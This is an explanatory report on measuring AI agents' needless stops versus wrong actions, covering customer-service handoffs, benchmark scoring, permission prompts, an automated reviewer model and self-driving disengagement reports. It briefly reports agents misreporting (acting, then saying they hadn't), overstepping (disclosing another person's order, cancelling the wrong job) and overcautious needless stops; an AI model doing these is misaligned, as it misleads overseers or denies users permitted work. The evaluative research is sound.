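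Graders also need a rule for needless stops. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which tests agents on software that imitates customers, calls a transfer unnecessary if the agent could have completed the request or refused it. If the returns policy clearly rules out a return, for example, the agent should normally refuse it rather than transfer the customer. The paper also describes a wrong action that a customer would be unlikely to report. The simulated customer switched identity halfway through a conversation, and the agent accepted the new identity and disclosed another person's order.

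Finally, an evaluation should report wrong actions and needless stops separately. Suppose grading suggests that the agent acted wrongly in 110 of the 1,000 conversations and stopped needlessly in 60. At $40 for a mistake and $8 for a review, the wrong actions cost $4,400 and the needless stops $480. Another agent with 60 wrong actions and 110 needless stops would also have made the right decision 83% of the time, but its errors would cost $3,280 instead of $4,880.

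Sorting the stops by cause also helps. Microsoft separates escalations required by a business rule, such as a rule covering transfers of more than $25,000, from those that followed repeated failures and those the user requested. If most needless stops come from the shop's own rules, complaining to the vendor won't reduce them.

The size of the sample limits what the audit can prove. If graders find mistakes in 20% of 200 transcripts, the true rate is probably between 14% and 26%, so a fall to 17% in the next audit could easily be chance. If the shop graded a larger share of handoffs than of other conversations, it must weight the results back to the original mix before calculating an overall error rate.

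### What ratings and repeat contacts showed at Alibaba

The study by Wang and colleagues is unusually informative because it ran a randomised experiment in a working service and measured quality in more than one way. It took place on Taobao in August 2024 and covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that took on standardised requests, while the other 345 continued as before. Workers with the agent could watch its chats and take over, and two monitoring programs handed chats to them when the request went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated.

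Only 5.8% of all chats were simple enough for the agent, which the study calls AI-eligible. The study compares AI-eligible chats handled by workers who had the agent with those handled by workers who didn't. The paper reports that having the agent cut chat duration by 16.8%, but that figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of duration, and the ordinary percentage is about 15%. Ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

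The retrial rate rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the data fit anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When the analysis was repeated by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Any difference between the number of problems the agent solved and the number people solved was probably modest, but these results don't show that the two were equal.

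A completion rate for the agent would also have left out its best effect, which was in the chats it couldn't take on. In those chats, workers who had the agent were about 1.8% faster and got ratings 0.091 points higher. They switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the agent freed up their attention. These chats made up 94.2% of the total, so the small gain in each outweighed the larger loss in the few the agent took on. The average rating across all chats rose by 0.055 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

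The researchers then divided the agent's chats by how they ended and compared each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled alone. The table shows the differences, with durations converted to ordinary percentages.

| How the chat ended | Share | Duration | Rating | Retrial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program handed it over because the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
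| A program handed it over because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.928 lower | 6 points higher |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.858 lower | No significant change |

A vendor's dashboard would show a completion rate of 35% for this agent, and the other 65% would look like one kind of failure. The largest group of handoffs, in which the request was beyond the agent, did little harm. Those customers waited longer but were as satisfied as customers who had a person from the start, and they were no more likely to come back.

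The handoffs caused by frustration went worst. They tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened, whereas the other two kinds came much earlier. The workers who took over sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other handoffs, and were less likely to offer help unprompted, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems impossible to salvage.

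Pay may have contributed. The paper describes a quality bonus for chats the agent couldn't take on, but mentions only payment by volume for AI-eligible chats. That might explain low effort in all of the agent's chats, but not why effort was lowest after the late, emotional handoffs, because the same pay applied to all of the agent's chats.

A completion rate counts the chats that the agent finished alone as successes. These chats were 48% shorter, as shown in the table (the paper gives this figure as 64.6%). Customers rated them 0.858 points lower, though only 17% of all chats in the study got a rating. The low ratings don't show that problems went unsolved, because these customers were no more likely to come back. The researchers think that people disliked how the agent communicated. A buyer who relied on ratings alone might make the agent hand over far more often when it would be better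 to change how it writes.

These comparisons between endings are weaker evidence than the overall results. The experiment assigned workers at random, but it didn't randomize which customers became frustrated. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, but they couldn't match on what happened afterwards. A chat that went badly enough to set off the frustration monitor was therefore compared with one that started similarly but may have gone smoothly, which makes the late handoffs look worse. The chats that the agent finished alone had already gone well enough to need no handoff, so the unchanged retrial rate may make the agent look better than it is, and the drop in ratings is more striking.

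For the same reason, the study can't prove that earlier handoffs would have won back the frustrated customers. Workers who chose to take over did so early and got better results, but Alibaba doesn't record whether those chats involved technical or emotional trouble, and some were probably easier to resolve. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that completion targets carry a risk. One way to raise the rate is to let the agent try for longer before it gives up, which would probably produce more late handoffs. An auditor should therefore record how far into the conversation each handoff came. The system dates from 2024, and a current model would probably finish more chats alone, but a frustrated customer who is handed over late is likely to be just as hard to win back.

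### Tests that reward guessing

AI developers have their own completion rate, the benchmark score. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks used to compare models, and most count only the tasks that the model got right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, where a coding agent passes if its change to the software passes the tests. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but judging by its scoring guide, an honest "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with made-up details.

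If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing can't lose. A model that is 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised tests for made-up answers won't help much while the main ones punish doubt. They propose changing the main tests and stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer loses

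t ÷ (1 − t)

points. With t at 0.80, the right threshold for the coffee machine example, a mistake costs four points. Answering then earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is above 0.80.

The arithmetic is the same as in a vendor's contract. An ordinary benchmark is like a contract that pays a fee per resolution, with a perfect audit and no penalty for mistakes, so the vendor's best threshold is zero. The four-point penalty is like a contract in which the vendor loses its fee for a wrong answer and also pays four times that fee, which is $3.96 at Fin's price.

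It is harder to show how much benchmarks affect the finished models, because developers also train them in other ways. The link is closest when developers train on the benchmark itself. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers can use the GSM8K problems in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. An answer without the right number earns nothing, so a model that admits doubt scores no better than one that answers wrongly. Guessing is most certain to score better than abstaining on multiple-choice questions, where even a blind guess is sometimes right. On questions with written answers, guessing helps only if the model has some chance of being correct.

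Several benchmarks from 2026 do score asking or abstaining. In ordinary coding tests, as Trinh and colleagues point out, an agent that guesses a missing requirement and gets lucky scores the same as one that asked. Their HiL-Bench therefore gives agents a separate score for their questions. *Recall* is the share of the missing facts that the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that were about a missing fact. The score is

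2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which is low if either number is low. An agent that finds four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

The models failed in opposite ways on the database tasks. GPT-5.4 asked questions about only 23% of the gaps, though 54% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 61% and 54%, but its scores on the software tasks were only 35% and 26%. A good score in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence about another. The gaps also tended to appear only after the agent had started. When the researchers gave Claude just the task description, without database access, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would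 miss most of what it needs to know.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing value, a broken tool or conflicting records. The agent should carry out one task, and in the other it should refuse or ask. It passes the pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always stops.

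The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks right when they should act but only 59.1% when they should stop. A benchmark that scored completion alone would have put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, by 91.7% to 76.5%. But on the tasks where stopping was right, Claude Opus 4.7 got 79.0% and Gemini 3 Flash got 43.6%. The developers have since released stronger models, but newer versions weren't reliably better at stopping. Across versions, the Claude and Gemini models got better at it, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

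Conflicting records were the hardest kind of problem, and the models passed 28% of those pairs on average. The coffee machine case is similar, because the customer's account goes beyond what the courier's record can settle. The models rarely failed for lack of evidence. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had seen it in a tool's result and carried on. The models were also not noticeably more careful before actions that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

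In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted first and then told the user that it hadn't or couldn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A grader who read only the agent's last message would record a sensible refusal, so an audit also has to check the log of actions.

These benchmarks also have limits. The tasks in *AgentAbstain* were generated by software, though three reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once. Half of the tasks call for stopping, a much higher share than most shops would see, and the score weights all mistakes equally. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will stop.

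A shop can build the same kind of test from its own conversations by changing one fact in each so that the right decision changes. If the customer returns the coffee machine on day 13, the agent should pay the refund without asking anyone. If only the date changes, to day 33, the agent should hand the case to a person. The shop can run fifty such pairs before it signs a contract and again each time the vendor changes the model.

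## Reading how users react to too many or too few stops

If an agent stops too often, users may switch off its prompts, approve them unread or cancel the service. If it stops too rarely, they may have to repair its mistakes or insist on dealing with a person, and they may cancel then too. Cancellations therefore push the vendor in both directions, but more strongly toward fewer stops, because users notice needless stops far more reliably than they notice mistakes.

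### Why churn is a lopsided pressure

A mistake can stay hidden for a long time, and someone other than the user may find it. If a coding agent removes a security check that looked redundant, the developer sees a finished task. A colleague may trace a breach to that change a year later, after the developer has renewed the subscription. In the coffee machine case, a customer who believes a wrong refusal never learns that it was a mistake.

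The shop can also miss wrong answers. It notices every handoff because it pays someone to deal with each one, but it learns of a wrong answer only if the customer comes back or an audit catches it.

Churn enters the earlier formula for the vendor's threshold twice, as a cost of stopping and as a cost of mistakes. Suppose a vendor charges a flat fee and loses money only when a user cancels. Let a be the chance that one stop makes the user cancel, b the chance that one error does so if the user notices it, and v the share of errors that users notice. The vendor's threshold is then

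1 − a ÷ (v × b).

The customer's value to the vendor doesn't affect the threshold, because a cancellation costs the vendor the same whatever caused it. Suppose a noticed error is ten times as likely as a stop to make someone cancel. If users notice half of all errors, the threshold is 0.80, which happens to be the right one in the coffee machine example. If they notice every error, it is 0.90, and the vendor would rather have the agent stop a little too often. If they notice a fifth, it falls to 0.50, and if they notice a tenth, the vendor does best when the agent never stops. Fear of losing customers therefore discourages too many stops more reliably than too few, unless errors are easy to see.

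Customers also have to be able to leave, which matters most when the vendor's fee already favours acting. With a fee of $0.99 per resolution, the vendor in the earlier example would want the right number of stops only if each wrong answer cost it about $4.46. If the shop's business is worth $10,000 to the vendor, each wrong answer would have to raise the chance of losing the shop by about 1 in 2,200 to cost that much. That is plausible for a shop that checks transcripts and could change vendors in a week, but much less plausible for one that has spent months connecting the agent to its order system.

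### What Claude Code's users do

Claude Code's software stops to ask for permission before certain actions, and the model stops to ask questions when it is unsure how to continue. Full auto-approval switches off the permission prompts, but the model can still ask questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users let Claude work without approving each step, and how often they interrupted it, in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

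That reading is reasonable, but the rise may have other causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of it may be people discovering they could change this. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. And the group with 750 sessions excludes developers who left early because they hated the prompts or who left after a bad mistake, so the figures are little help in measuring churn.

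Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

The reasons for these stops are more useful than the totals. When Claude stopped itself, 35% of the time it was offering a choice between approaches, and only 11% of the time was it seeking approval for an action. When users interrupted, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the interruptions in the first group were probably cases in which Claude should have asked. (Claude also did the sorting, so the percentages are approximate.)

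*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Of the developers who gave this reason, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. A developer who switches off permission prompts may therefore still want the agent to ask more questions about what the task means.

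Anthropic's data can't show whether fewer approvals caused more harm. Among its own employees, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product were improving over the same months. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with a mistake nobody had noticed by the end of the session could easily count as a success.

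### Approval fatigue

People who get too many requests for approval can develop *approval fatigue* and click "approve" each time without checking, much as clinicians with alert fatigue start to ignore alerts. Drivers can react the same way to reminders to watch the road. An agent that stops too often can therefore end up with the same problem as one that stops too rarely, because nobody is checking what it does.

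Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and gives this as a reason for building the mode, in which Claude Code makes permission decisions itself. But a high acceptance rate shows inattention only if we also know how many requests users should have refused. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer would accept 99%.

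In auto mode, a separate model reviews the riskier actions before they run. It should catch cases like one in Anthropic's incident log, where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer route, and it stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

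Anthropic says this substantially improved things for people who had been skipping every prompt, but arguably made things worse for those who read each one carefully. The effect on safety therefore depends on how many people were in each group, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, built a similar mode, Auto-review, for similar reasons. According to company figures in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The post contrasts the 7% with some business customers who previously had about 40% of actions blocked. This is misleading because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions, and those customers may have had unusually strict rules. The post gives no rate for missed dangerous actions and no data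 on cancellations. Auto-review is now the default for new users, so its popularity won't be good evidence that people prefer it.

Independent surveys support the claim that many people approve without looking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. But 22% refused to give blanket permission because they preferred to decide each time.

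Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, so approval prompts may protect users least when agents do more on their own. These figures are self-reported, and the real ones could well be worse.

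*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. About 40% of those seven went through when people had to approve every action, and about 46% when a model reviewed the actions. A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and about 60% went through. Members of that group mostly chose the rule "ask me", then approved the request when it came. They saw about 11 prompts instead of the first group's 18, but that didn't make them more careful. No real money or files were at stake, which may have made people more relaxed.

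It is harder to show that approval fatigue leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them, or 28%, the user had allowed actions without prompts. But Anthropic's users were running 20% to over 40% of their sessions with auto-approval on. If users of other agents behaved similarly, 28% is about what one would expect even if auto-approval made no difference. To settle the question, a vendor would have to randomly assign similar users different numbers of prompts and then check their work for damage.

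Vendors can also reduce prompts without giving the agent more power to do harm. One way is to run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its mistakes can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Mistakes do less harm in a sandbox, so the right threshold for acting without asking is lower too. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

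### Questions that users like

Some stops don't annoy people. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or arranging a group dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away. Each person received one good answer and two that broke a stated requirement.

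People who answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood them better. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. The effect was stronger for mistakes close to the subject of a question. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. Users would be more likely to accept an answer that respected this choice but missed the deadline than one with a mistake on a subject the assistant hadn't asked about.

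The result shows that satisfaction is a poor test of whether a stop was useful. A vendor worried about churn could add a few pleasant questions that keep users happy and make them less likely to notice the agent's errors. The result doesn't show that users enjoy questions in general, because the researchers selected relevant questions and asked only two at a time.

### Why customers avoid a chatbot that may pass them on

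Customers can also refuse to use an AI agent because they anticipate a handoff. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) investigated why, starting with a survey of 400 people about a recent customer-service contact. Chatbots had resolved roughly 34% to 42% of requests and live agents 79% to 87%. But more than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of live-agent users.

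The researchers then tested this choice in an experiment. Participants could queue for a live agent who always solved the problem, or go straight to a chatbot that might fail, in which case they had to queue for a live agent. In a typical version, the live agent took 40 seconds, including 20 in the queue. The chatbot took 20 seconds, and a failure added another 40. If the chatbot had a 75% chance of success, it took 30 seconds on average, which was faster than the live agent. Participants made 33 such choices and then had to sit through three of them in real time, so slower choices could mean a longer wait.

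Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the chatbot in about half the choices (5.5 of every 11). To find out why people picked it less often, the researchers compared three versions of the experiment, with 597 participants in the final analysis.

The simplest version removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" along with all uncertainty. One option had a single stage of service and the other always had two. People picked the two-stage option an average of 4.47 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long, so they disliked being passed on even when they knew how long it would take. They picked that option even less when the second stage became uncertain again. Adding the labels made a further difference only when waits were long. In a separate test, where the human and the chatbot worked in the same way, 49 out of 100 people chose the human. Most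 of the reluctance therefore came from the prospect of a transfer, not from dislike of a machine. When a later experiment put a real person in the live-agent role, chatbot use fell by another 7 percentage points, so the tests that used only labels had probably underestimated the dislike of machines.

This gives a company a reason to make its agent hand over less often, but the experiments suggest better remedies. People used the chatbot more when they were shown the average total time for each option, especially when waits were long. When waits were short, they also used it more if it admitted that it couldn't solve a problem instead of always proposing a solution. When waits were long, always proposing a solution had no detectable benefit. In a simulation based on these choices, Kagan and colleagues gave customers a slightly shorter queue if the chatbot hadn't solved their problem. The shorter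 queue alone cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%, and all three measures together cut them by up to 19.7%.

The waits lasted seconds, the live agent never failed, and nobody had a real problem to solve. Choosing a different channel is also a milder reaction than leaving a company. The results are still a good reason to try making handoffs faster before reducing their number.

### Klarna's return to human service

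Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known case of a firm that automated customer service and then brought people back. According to Gizmodo, it claimed its chatbots handled two-thirds of service conversations within their first month. It also claimed they did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he promised customers could always reach a human, and Klarna was testing a scheme in which staff log in and work remotely.

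The change was smaller than many headlines suggested. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna would still not replace most employees who left, although it would hire freelance customer-service agents. Later that month Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, described the company as getting smarter about AI. Klarna has continued both to hire customer-service agents and to use AI. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still counted Klarna among the companies that had restored customer-service hiring. That month Klarna also gave some users an AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

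IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* attributes the reversal to a "customer backlash", but Klarna hasn't published complaints or cancellations that would confirm this. The strongest evidence is Siemiatkowski's own statement about quality. Klarna had more reason to correct the problem than an outside vendor would, because the customers were its own and could often pay another way. Even so, the impressive completion figure was available after a month, while Klarna publicly admitted lower quality only after it had paused hiring for more than a year.

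### What to track

**Approving requests too quickly to have read them.** People read about four words a second, so someone who approves a 40-word request in two seconds hasn't read all of it. But an experienced developer can recognise a familiar command at a glance, so it is better to compare how quickly people approve routine and risky requests. If they approve deleting a database as quickly as running a test, they have probably stopped reading. A company can check by occasionally inserting a request that its staff should refuse, with the action disabled.

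When users switch prompts off, the record should show which prompts they switched off and what the agent had been asking about just before. Letting the agent run one code formatter without asking suggests that the user found a few prompts needless, while blanket permission suggests that the user has given up on prompts altogether. Anthropic found that many users had set up blanket rules for convenience, and its auto mode now ignores the most dangerous kinds of these rules. Users who got fewer prompts because the vendor changed the default should be counted separately.

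**Repeat requests for a person.** A customer who asks for a person once may only be stating a preference, but if they have to ask twice, the agent has probably failed to stop when it should have. A count of these failures should include customers who give up after asking. It should also include those who ask in their first message, since they may have learned from an earlier visit that the agent wasn't worth trying. At Alibaba, the handoffs that followed a customer's frustration got the worst ratings, so it also helps to record how long each customer had to insist.

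**Cancellations after errors and after interruptions.** Comparing cancellation rates can mislead even when the rates are correct, because users don't cancel over errors they never notice. Suppose 4% of users normally cancel in a month. Of 1,000 users who reported a serious error, 9% cancel, and of 1,000 who got unusually many prompts, 6% do, which suggests that errors drive away more users. But suppose an audit finds another 4,000 users whose agent made a similar error that they never noticed, and they cancel at the normal 4%. Across all 5,000 users affected by errors, the cancellation rate is then only 1 percentage point above normal, compared with 2 points for prompts. A vendor that looked only at cancellations would conclude that its agent should ask less often, even if the errors had done far more damage.

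Heavy users complicate this further, because they see more prompts and more errors than other people but are less likely to cancel. A vendor can avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar users to see more or fewer prompts, then auditing the work of both groups. A shop can make a rougher comparison using its own order records. It checks whether the customers its audit found were wrongly refused bought anything in the following six months, and whether similar customers whom the agent handed to staff did. The vendor usually can't see those orders, so the shop has to make the comparison itself.

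## Judging published counts of stops: the case of self-driving cars

Vendors of AI agents rarely have to publish how often their agents stop. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to do so since 2014, in yearly disengagement reports. The reports gave the public a rare view of the technology but also gave each company a reason to want fewer stops, whether or not its cars were getting safer.

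### What companies had to report

The rule covered every company with a permit to test on public roads, with or without a person in the driver's seat. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology has failed or safe operation requires the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, who or what initiated the switch, and the cause in plain language. It also had to report each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

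The word "requires" leaves a lot to the company. Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles close to the car. If the car would have slowed down anyway, safety arguably didn't require the takeover, and the company could leave it out. Templeton (2021), in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, lists other takeovers that companies might treat differently, such as those that follow a software fault or spare other drivers a wait. (Brad Templeton worked for Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, until 2013 and still owned some Google stock.)

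The reports leave out simulations and driving on private roads, in other states, or under a deployment permit. They also leave out driver-assistance systems, which need a human to watch the road. Tesla was testing software called "full self driving" in 2020 but reported no autonomous test miles for that year because it classed the software as driver assistance.

The California DMV announced that companies logged more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the period covered by the latest annual figures. It did not announce a total for disengagements.

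### How the count became a ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives a single number that makes companies easy to rank. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise, about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. A DMV spokesman said at the time, and the agency still says, that the reports aren't meant for comparing companies, which test in different places and for different purposes.

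Comparing companies by their published counts can be very misleading. In the 2016 reports, Waymo listed 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles, while Bosch listed more than 1,400 in 983 miles. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) points out that this doesn't make Waymo's cars thousands of times safer, because each company counted in its own way.

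Once the number is public, every stop hurts the company's reputation, and the harm grows as the score improves. A company with 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles has a score of 1,000 miles per disengagement, and one more disengagement lowers it by 1%. If the company had only 10 disengagements over the same distance, its score would be 10,000, and one more would lower it by 9%.

Even a fairly small penalty for stopping could lead a company to accept a much larger risk of collision, because a takeover costs so much less than a collision. As an invented example, suppose a takeover costs $10 in lost testing time and a collision costs $1 million, all of which the company pays. The driver should then take over whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 100,000. If each takeover is also published as a disengagement and costs the company $10,000 in reputation, the company does best if the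 driver waits until the chance is about 1 in 100.

### Four ways to improve the score

A company can raise its miles per disengagement by improving the car, which makes it safer. It can also raise the figure without making the car safer, by choosing easier roads, reporting fewer takeovers, or getting its test drivers to take over later.

There is some evidence of real improvement. Waymo's reported rate fell from 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had done nothing, and the number of simulated collisions fell from 13 to 9 while its mileage rose by half. That is a drop of about 54% per mile, though with so few collisions much of it could be chance. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016, but the June figure is based on less than five miles of driving, so it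 means very little.

A company can improve its score by driving on easier roads, without changing the car. Suppose it drives 50,000 miles on city streets, with a disengagement every 1,000 miles, and 50,000 on freeways, with one every 10,000. It has 55 disengagements and scores about 1,800 miles per disengagement. If it moves 40,000 of the city miles to freeways, it has 19 disengagements and scores about 5,300. A rival whose cars are twice as reliable on both kinds of road, but drive 80% of their miles in the city, would score only about 2,400.

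The claim that companies did this is mostly suspicion. Fenwick (2020), an article from a law firm, says some people in the industry accused competitors of making their miles easier over time, but it doesn't name the competitors. The reports can't be used to check the accusation, because they give the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. The accusation doesn't fit at least one leader, Cruise, which did all its 2019 California testing in the hills and traffic of San Francisco.

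The evidence that companies left out takeovers is much better. Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year, according to Harris, but the company reported only the takeovers in which its simulation showed the car doing something unsafe. Even if "many thousands" meant just 2,000, Waymo left out about 94% of its takeovers in 2016. It didn't hide this, and it had a reasonable argument that the unreported takeovers hadn't been needed for safety.

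Templeton thinks Waymo's method was probably right, because drivers should take over whenever they have doubts, without worrying about a government report. But the method depends on what the company counts as unsafe. Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, gives a hypothetical example in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020). If a company reports only simulated collisions, it can leave out a case where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. Waymo's test was broader, since only 9 of its 124 reported disengagements would have ended in a collision.

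Telling test drivers to take over later would be the most dangerous way to improve the score, but the evidence that companies do this is weaker than for the other ways. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and formerly head of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagements puts pressure on test drivers. Koopman imagines a driver who lets the car run a red light on an empty street to protect the numbers, but says he isn't accusing companies of doing such things on purpose. Neither gives a real case. But the reports would look the same even if this happened often, because a driver who waits too long adds nothing to the count when nothing goes wrong.

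### What two years of reports contained

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed the 14,778 disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023. The study came from a safety centre at the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, and the cars initiated the rest.

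Many of the drivers were just being cautious, so the 86% figure doesn't show how often the software missed a danger. Their employers had told them to be cautious, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies wanted late takeovers. But the figure is still a reason to worry about AI agents that work without a safety driver, because their own stops correspond only to the other 14%.

Only 4% of the reports had distinct descriptions. Companies reused the same wording in the rest, so there were just 238 different descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023. Bosch alone wrote 45% of the 304. Some of the repeated phrases explained very little. According to Fenwick, Toyota's research institute described nearly all its disengagements in earlier reports as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement".

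Totals for the whole industry are hard to interpret too, because Apple filed about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. The share of disengagements that Khan and colleagues attributed to planning errors, such as choosing a bad path, fell from 30% to 9% between those years. This drop may not reflect progress across the industry, because different companies were reporting, and those that stayed had changed their software, their routes and the way they described problems. Two companies also dominated an earlier study that Khan and colleagues review, accounting for about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. The researchers left them out because the two companies gave every human takeover the same description.

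### Whether the reports did more harm than good

By 2020 several of the top-ranked companies were criticizing the disengagement measure. Waymo said it gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Urmson argued that the quality of the miles mattered more. Waymo and Cruise had the best scores among the leading testers, so they had no bad results to excuse, though any company might prefer to disclose less. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies weren't properly explaining their disengagements. The repetitive descriptions in the later reports support that criticism.

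In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), Templeton objects on safety grounds. He argues that the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when the public needed to know whether the testing was safe, and that it was pushing companies to act unsafely to improve a useless number. Even a good prototype may kill someone if its driver hesitates to take over, whereas an alert driver may keep a poor one from endangering anybody. Templeton has suggested making a self-driving car's crash cost the company two or three times what a negligent human driver would owe. That would penalise errors instead of stops, so it would encourage drivers to take over sooner.

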